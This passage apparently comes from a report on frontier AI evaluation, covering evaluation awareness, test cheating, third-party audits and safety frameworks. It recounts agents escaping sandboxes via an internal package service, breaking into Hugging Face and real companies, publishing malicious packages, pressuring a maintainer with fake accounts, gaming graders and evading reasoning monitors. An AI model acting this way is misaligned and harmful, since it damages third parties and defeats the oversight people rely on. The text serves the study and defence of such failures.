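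Evaluators need the false-alarm rate as well as the 96% to judge whether the model can tell tests from real use, because a model that voiced the same suspicion everywhere would score just as high. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of tests and 10% of real sessions, and one session in 1,000 is a test. In 100,000 sessions, its suspicions would be right 80 times and wrong 9,990 times. If it broke rules only when it suspected a test, nearly all of its violations would still happen in real use.

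### Why silence proves little

Evaluators cannot discard the attempts in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese summary of AISI's December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Noticing that a server looks fake probably takes much less reasoning than those problems, so a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

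AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can reveal that it recognises a test even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but both could distinguish test scenarios from real ones when asked. Counting only unprompted remarks would therefore have underestimated the newer model's awareness.

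Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company tries hard to avoid training on models' written reasoning, because this could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs.

### Scoring without doing the task

AISI defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The label does not imply intent to deceive. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked tried to cheat in some of AISI's hacking tests. Models commonly searched the web for solutions, attacked machines other than the target and probed the test software for answers. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that the details of training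 matter a good deal.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, whose 25 scenarios tempt models to raise their score without completing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. These rates depend on the scenarios, so evaluators still need to check a model with a low rate for cheating on other tests.

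Agent tests are especially vulnerable to cheating. In the CAISI article *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman point out that agents can cheat on a task with the same tools they need to complete it. An agent that can run code has many more ways to get a passing result than one that can only answer questions, and the test's designer has to anticipate them.

Agents can pass some tests without completing the task, even when they don't cheat. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) reports that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes and that SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, ran too few checks on submitted code. Such faults can make an agent's score up to 100% too high or too low in relative terms. The paper includes a checklist for benchmark designers, and applying it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, reduced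 the overestimate of performance by 33%.

A designer therefore has to check that an agent with the relevant ability can solve the task, and that only a real solution passes. Running an agent that does nothing is a simple way to test the scoring. The designer should also have a person or program complete each task by the intended route, because an impossible task leaves cheating as the only way to pass. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

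Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score the affected exercises. Suppose the company's model passed 104 of 130 exercises, or 80%, but 13 of the passes used a copied solution. Counting those 13 as failures gives 70%, while leaving them out gives 91 of 117, or about 78%. Neither figure is clearly right, because the model might have solved some of the 13 without copying. The company should close the loophole and run those exercises again, or at least report the range from 70% to 80%.

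### The limits of reading transcripts

NIST warns that cheating can be rare enough for spot checks of transcripts to miss it. If 10 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, an evaluator who read 50 at random would have about a 60% chance of seeing none. CAISI and AISI both use AI reviewers to cover more transcripts. AISI checked its AI reviewer against cases that people had identified, but still treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

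Neither questioning a model afterwards nor reading its reasoning reliably reveals cheating. When questioned in AISI's experiments, models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides when to write reasoning. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action.

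AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and knows of no successful cheating in them, but it cannot rule out cheating its reviewers missed. These reviews take time, which is scarce when developers release models quickly. In the worst case, cheating can invalidate a result. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

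In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection but could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work.

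The agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

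Impossible tasks were a major factor. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in, so the high budgets that help evaluators measure a model's full ability can increase the risk of an escape.

Most of the agents had already used the benchmark's public code to work out the answers they needed, but they had also read that the grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the rest of the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

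OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff received an alert on 27 June but decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the breach to its own agents. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

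### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three were attempting exercises, built by the security company Irregular, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional firm. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

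Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records. It continued after identifying the company as real in its reasoning. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic later reran that model from points in the transcript and found that it usually continued the attack, so the stop may have been due to chance.

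Anthropic has since found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company's first search had missed some transcripts. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic has also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Its later tests gave reasons to doubt those statements. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. The model was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that its answer was private (27%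 against 13%).

Stronger hints that the systems were real made Mythos 5 acknowledge the possibility more often but did not significantly change its behaviour. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the faulty set-up.

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had given the models internet access on purpose. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

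### Containment after July

Anthropic paused its hacking tests, and OpenAI shut down ExploitGym. Both companies then published new rules, most of which correspond to something that had gone wrong:

| Practice | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, with a check before every evaluation | Claude models got online through a connection nobody had meant to leave open |
| Several independent barriers | One shared service gave OpenAI's agents a way out |
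| Tasks that have a solution | Agents stuck on unsolved tasks looked for answers elsewhere |
| Limits phrased as instructions ("do not use the internet") | Anthropic's prompts made a false claim about the environment instead |
| Live monitoring that can end a run | OpenAI's agents were active for days before staff stopped them |

Anthropic also wants evaluators, before the real test, to have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored during tests with tools. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

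OpenAI found that its commercial set-up and instructions can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But evaluators cannot simply turn every commercial safeguard back on, because the test would then no longer measure the model's full ability. Clear limits in the prompt should interfere less with that measurement, since they rule out targets rather than techniques, but they are not enough alone. When Anthropic added a reminder of the permitted targets just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

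### More realistic tests, monitoring and models' internals

Evaluators can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests more realistic. OpenAI has found that this gets harder with each generation of models, because stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool outputs or obstacles that look planted. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations. The most realistic test of a model's hacking ability would use the real internet, but containment rules now restrict this.

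When Anthropic tried to recreate the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The newer models may have learned to behave better, or the test may have measured something other than their real-world conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test recognition explains the improvement.

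*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. In the paper's experiments, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, since the suspicion may explain the behaviour.

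Monitoring real use avoids having to build a convincing imitation, and OpenAI learned from it that its warnings test was too pessimistic. But it comes too late to inform a release decision unless staff have already used the model internally. Monitors can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the July incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. For the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident only because the reasoning mentioned the harm. Evaluators would benefit from running a monitor both with and without the reasoning.

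Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one experiment, AISI researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused 64% of the runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

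Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a written description and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. The descriptions can contain made-up details, and the second tool scores only single words. The tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements about the simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

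## Outside evaluators: access and independence

When a company evaluates its own model, its staff write the threat model, tune the prompts and judge the results, and their employer wants to release the model. An outside evaluator has less reason to hope for a good score and may notice what the staff overlook.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for outsiders. They can confirm the company's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, test the model with their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks. An outsider who only supplies expertise may improve the company's tests but does not check its conclusions.

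### What an outside evaluator needs

Suppose the company asks a security firm to check its claim that the finished product gives novices little help with hacking. In a few days, the firm can run tests it already has, but it probably cannot build new practice servers or repeat runs that went wrong. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

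The firm, like a red team, also needs a version of the model with fewer safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Although the model's written reasoning has gaps, it can help show whether the model failed an exercise because it lacked the ability, refused, or treated the server as possibly fake.

Internal information helps outside evaluators decide what to test. If they know which attacks have already beaten the filters, they can try variations instead of rediscovering them. If they know that the developer tried 20 prompts, they can ask which of them produced the reported score. An assurance without such details is less useful because evaluators have to trust the developer, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own results.

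Finally, the firm has to be free to publish. Otherwise the company could commission five evaluations and release the two it likes.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues combine time, information and access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see some of the model's internal workings, and with white-box access they can see all of them. More access should reduce false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that the test misses.

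| Level | What evaluators get | False negatives it reduces | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Versions with fewer safeguards, written reasoning, filters on or off, basic facts about training; at least 20 business days | Abilities hidden behind refusals and filters | An evaluator could misuse the unguarded version or leak the filters' weaknesses |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible outputs, and details of the company's test methods | Rare behaviour, and abilities that appear only after further training | Output probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked fine-tuning methods could help attackers |
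| AL3 (white-box) | Also internal activity, full test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Behaviour that prompting alone does not bring out, including some deliberate underperformance | An evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or leak its training methods |

The second level, grey-box access, lets evaluators use output probabilities to measure how likely a rare answer is. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, but only if they have thought of the answer beforehand.

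Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the EU Code, with AL1 as "best practice", though this is their own interpretation. Some evaluators of leading models have had far less time than AL1 requires. The paper considers AL2 feasible for developers because evaluators can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

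Evaluation awareness has strengthened the case for deeper access. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites its experiments with OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, something an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot do. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

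Apollo also cites Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, which found unspoken signs of test awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as a developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 result is a good reason for it. The benefit of access to internal activity is less certain, since Anthropic itself still trusts written reasoning more.

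### Auditing a company

Even with full access to one model, the security firm would learn little about the company's other models or how its managers make decisions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They use "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from one part, and they describe four ways to make it:

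- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer apply.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not.
- The public product is secure, but a thief could steal the model itself and run it without filters.

A flawless evaluation of ChatGPT, for example, would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

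Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels depend on the access described above, how much of the company auditors examine, and whether they accept any of the company's claims without checking them.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an interface, company statements, some interviews | Differences between written policy and practice; undisclosed systems |
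| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Grey-box tests, reruns of some company tests, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-3 (high) | Years | White-box access, continuous monitoring, records of all computing use, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitors |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

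After an AAL-1 audit, the security firm could say that it spent three weeks on the product and found no sign that it helps novices break into servers. After an AAL-2 audit, it could add that it had reproduced some of the company's results and confirmed that managers followed their own release rules. It could rule out a hidden, more dangerous model only at the higher levels, because doing so requires accounting for the company's use of computing power.

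Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 in early 2027 at best. Their cost estimates, which they stress are loose, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. At those prices, a company that released six models a year and commissioned an AAL-1 audit for each would pay $1.8 million to $3.6 million, which might pay for a year of AAL-3. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal.

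### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard

Evaluators have also set conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its launch, lists speakers from METR, RAND, SecureBio and others. Its standard, AEF-1 (2025), sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities and helped to write AEF-1, describes how it applies the standard under five headings:

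- **Access and resources.** Evaluators need enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, and says so in its report if its access was insufficient.
- **Conflicts of interest.** Payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators disclose their funding and other ties.
- **Autonomy.** Evaluators choose their methods and control the analysis and the write-up.
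- **Transparency.** Reports include the tests, settings, results, model versions and length of access.
- **Sensitive information.** Evaluators may withhold hazardous details and trade secrets, but developers may not use redaction to hide poor results.

AEF-1 binds the evaluators who adopt it, but not the developers they depend on. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published in September 2026, describes SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model. AEF-1 says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to five, but SecureBio got four and had to narrow its assessment. Although the standard did not get SecureBio more time, it gave readers a reason to treat the findings with caution.

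*Audit Cards* (2025), a study of published evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had.

### Dependence on developers

A developer usually chooses its evaluators, decides what they may see and often pays them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

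Developers can also control publication. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company reviews and approves evaluators' publications for confidentiality and accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all its evaluators regardless of their results, and has let several publish their work. But its sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A version without safeguards may never be released, so an evaluator who tests one under these terms could need OpenAI's permission indefinitely to publish the findings. That is hard to reconcile with AEF-1's rule on redaction unless OpenAI rarely withholds permission.

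Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that its need for access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with AI company employees. Apollo, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be fairly compensated.

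Personal ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

Evaluators with the deepest access may also have the closest ties to the developer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. An embedded evaluator can see far more than one who gets four days with an interface, but readers have to trust that Accenture would report a serious problem at a business partner. The two companies' press releases did not mention this conflict of interest.

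### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also rely on employees who will answer their questions. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

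Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

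In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders cannot tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or punished critics. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators if they don't know what they are allowed to share. The letter thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without revealing anything about the three cases.

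### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A stolen model could be used without its filters, and a leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally reveal one company's methods to another. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to prove that they can protect information before they receive it, and to receive only the minimum necessary. Anthropic's misunderstanding with Irregular over internet access supports the security concern.

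Outside evaluations also take up staff time and can delay a release. During a 20-day evaluation, the developer may change the model so much that the findings no longer apply. The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work well, and that evaluators use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

Some of these problems have practical solutions. Evaluators can work on the developer's premises or through temporary accounts that record what they do. Companies preparing for a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Anthropic and AISI have tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the evaluator's test, though only on small systems. Disclosing only the "minimum necessary" is a reasonable rule for trade secrets, but if the developer alone decides what is necessary,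 it can easily use the rule to withhold embarrassing results.

### Possible remedies

Accreditation would address evaluators' quality. Brundage and colleagues propose graded certificates and a body that could revoke them, modelled on the board that has overseen US company auditors since the Enron scandal. They also want standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. But strict rules could leave too few auditors. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An evaluator that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%, and there are barely that many leading developers.

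Pooled funding would make evaluators' pay depend less on pleasing a client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading companies pay into a common fund and that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members. The industry would still be paying, so independent people would need to choose the evaluators. The fund would not solve METR's problem, because METR depends on companies for access rather than fees.

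Government evaluators do not depend on developers' fees, and they can draw on classified information about weapons. But official status does not guarantee adequate access where developers grant it voluntarily, as in the case of AISI, which had only a short time with Sonnet 4.5. Governments may also lack staff or come under political pressure, which is why Brundage and colleagues want private auditors as well.

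Legal protection would help researchers who test models without a developer's invitation. Speakers at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for "safe harbors", which would shield good-faith evaluators from legal action. Brundage and colleagues would limit this protection to evaluators who follow established practices, so that it does not excuse carelessness. The protection would reduce the legal risk of testing released products and publishing the results, but it would not give researchers access to unreleased models or a company's internal records.

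In September 2026, six US companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but under a pledge they can still negotiate the terms. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

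## From test results to a release decision

The model repairs 80% of the faulty attack code, the red team has found 12 ways past the filters, and an outside firm has checked the work. The company's managers must now decide whether to release the product. If they first see the results with a launch date approaching, they can find reasons for almost any decision. A frontier safety framework is meant to prevent this by stating beforehand what the company must do in response to particular results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such documents, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

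### How a framework works

The central element is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google sets each one by tracing the main routes to a severe harm and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. For example, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

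Google then proceeds in four steps:

1. Before a new model's first release outside the company, staff run "early warning evaluations", which are tests based on specific threat models.
2. If the model reaches an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, experts assess how close it is to that level and staff prepare a response plan.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff secure it against theft, add safeguards such as filters and user verification, and test them. They also write a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the remaining risk is acceptable.
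4. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether it is acceptable.

Google doesn't identify the governance function in the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether a safety committee or the executives responsible for the launch make the decision. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe.

### The safety margin

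The safety margin is the gap between the warning level and the dangerous level. It has to allow for how much models improve between tests and for any ability the tests fail to bring out.

Suppose security specialists judge that the company's model would become dangerous at 90% on the attack-code exercises. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, and the company runs its full set of tests every four months, so a model could gain 12 points between runs. Criminals with more time to refine their prompts might raise its score by another 6 points. The alert threshold should therefore be no higher than 90 − 12 − 6 = 72%, which the model has already exceeded.

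Testing every two months would allow a threshold of 78%. If progress doubled to 6 points a month and the company still tested every four months, the threshold would have to fall to 60%. Better elicitation would shrink the 6-point allowance, though the company would have to be sure it was trying as hard as its adversaries. A cautious company would also subtract several points from the threshold for sampling error.

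Google says it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress outpaces its margin. It tries to give models the tools and computing power that outsiders would probably use. It makes an exception for AI research, where it also uses records of its own progress because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff.

Google can also update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible when the threshold was too low. But Google does not publish the threshold scores in its framework, so readers cannot tell whether an update corrects the threshold or is merely convenient.

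Reaching an alert threshold is a reason to investigate, not proof of danger. Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings of risk. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

### Gemini 4 Argon

Two earlier Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. This comes from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card (a short public summary), as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents.

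Google could not give the same assurance about its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September Google withheld Argon from the public for the time being. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the first outside users were a group of trusted cyber defenders, and that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

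Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) followed in October. For weapons, Google assessed the model against both the critical and the tracked level, ran additional fixed tests, brought in outside testers, and looked for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. It also tested for hacking and manipulation, tried to break the safeguards, and examined how far Argon cheats or oversteps its instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the main conclusions:

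| Threshold | What it means | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber uplift level 1 (critical) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Cannot rule out that Argon is approaching it |
| CBRN uplift level 1 (critical) | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Cannot rule out that Argon is approaching it, for biological information |
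| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Enough ability to evade basic oversight that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Cannot rule out that Argon is approaching it |
| AI research acceleration level 1 (critical) | AI progress speeds up substantially from historical rates | No significant end-to-end acceleration, though AI now does some parts of the work |

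The first three conclusions are about the model without safeguards, and they are weaker than a finding that Argon has reached the thresholds. Anthropic took precautions against biological weapons on similar grounds. Acting on doubt is safer than waiting for proof, but "cannot rule out" could describe a model just below the threshold or one well past it, so readers learn little about the size of the danger.

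Google responded with safeguards, monitoring and a staged release. The Hindustan Times article *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* quotes a Google executive saying that trusted defenders and Google's own teams would get Argon without its cyber guardrails. For those users, protection depends on Google's choice of whom to trust rather than on filters. Google's framework allows this because it treats small private releases as potentially much less risky than public ones.

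The evidence on stealth is mixed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. In thezvi's reading of the report, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. It also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models.

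The report is 217 pages long, but readers still cannot check some of the most important steps. thezvi often could not tell what a score meant, and found that Google described its safeguards only vaguely, to protect trade secrets. Google also compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, always in ways that favoured Argon. The separate model card says that red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which readers cannot interpret without knowing the thresholds.

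### What outsiders need from a model report

Google's reporting has at least become much fuller. Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) that Google published the report weeks after the model and that an AI governance expert called it "meager".

A longer report is not necessarily easier to check, and a group of researchers has proposed a standard, STREAM, for what developers should disclose. Its first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. It asks what a developer tested, how it ran the test and how the results informed its decisions. The same questions suit the company's hacking test. Readers would need to know:

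- which threat the exercises represent, with a sample exercise;
- which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, tools and token limits;
- how many attempts the model had, how the evaluators marked them, and the margin of error;
- how well people do on the same exercises;
- which score would have led the company to a different decision.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so each company could have disclosed more by following its competitors' examples. All three reports were weak on sample test items and full lists of elicitation settings. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these results are a poor guide to current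 reports.

Developers often don't report what score would have changed their conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives the example of OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI did not explain how it had reached that view or which results would have changed it. Without that information, readers can't judge the conclusion, even if they can check every measurement in the report.

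### Scoring the frameworks

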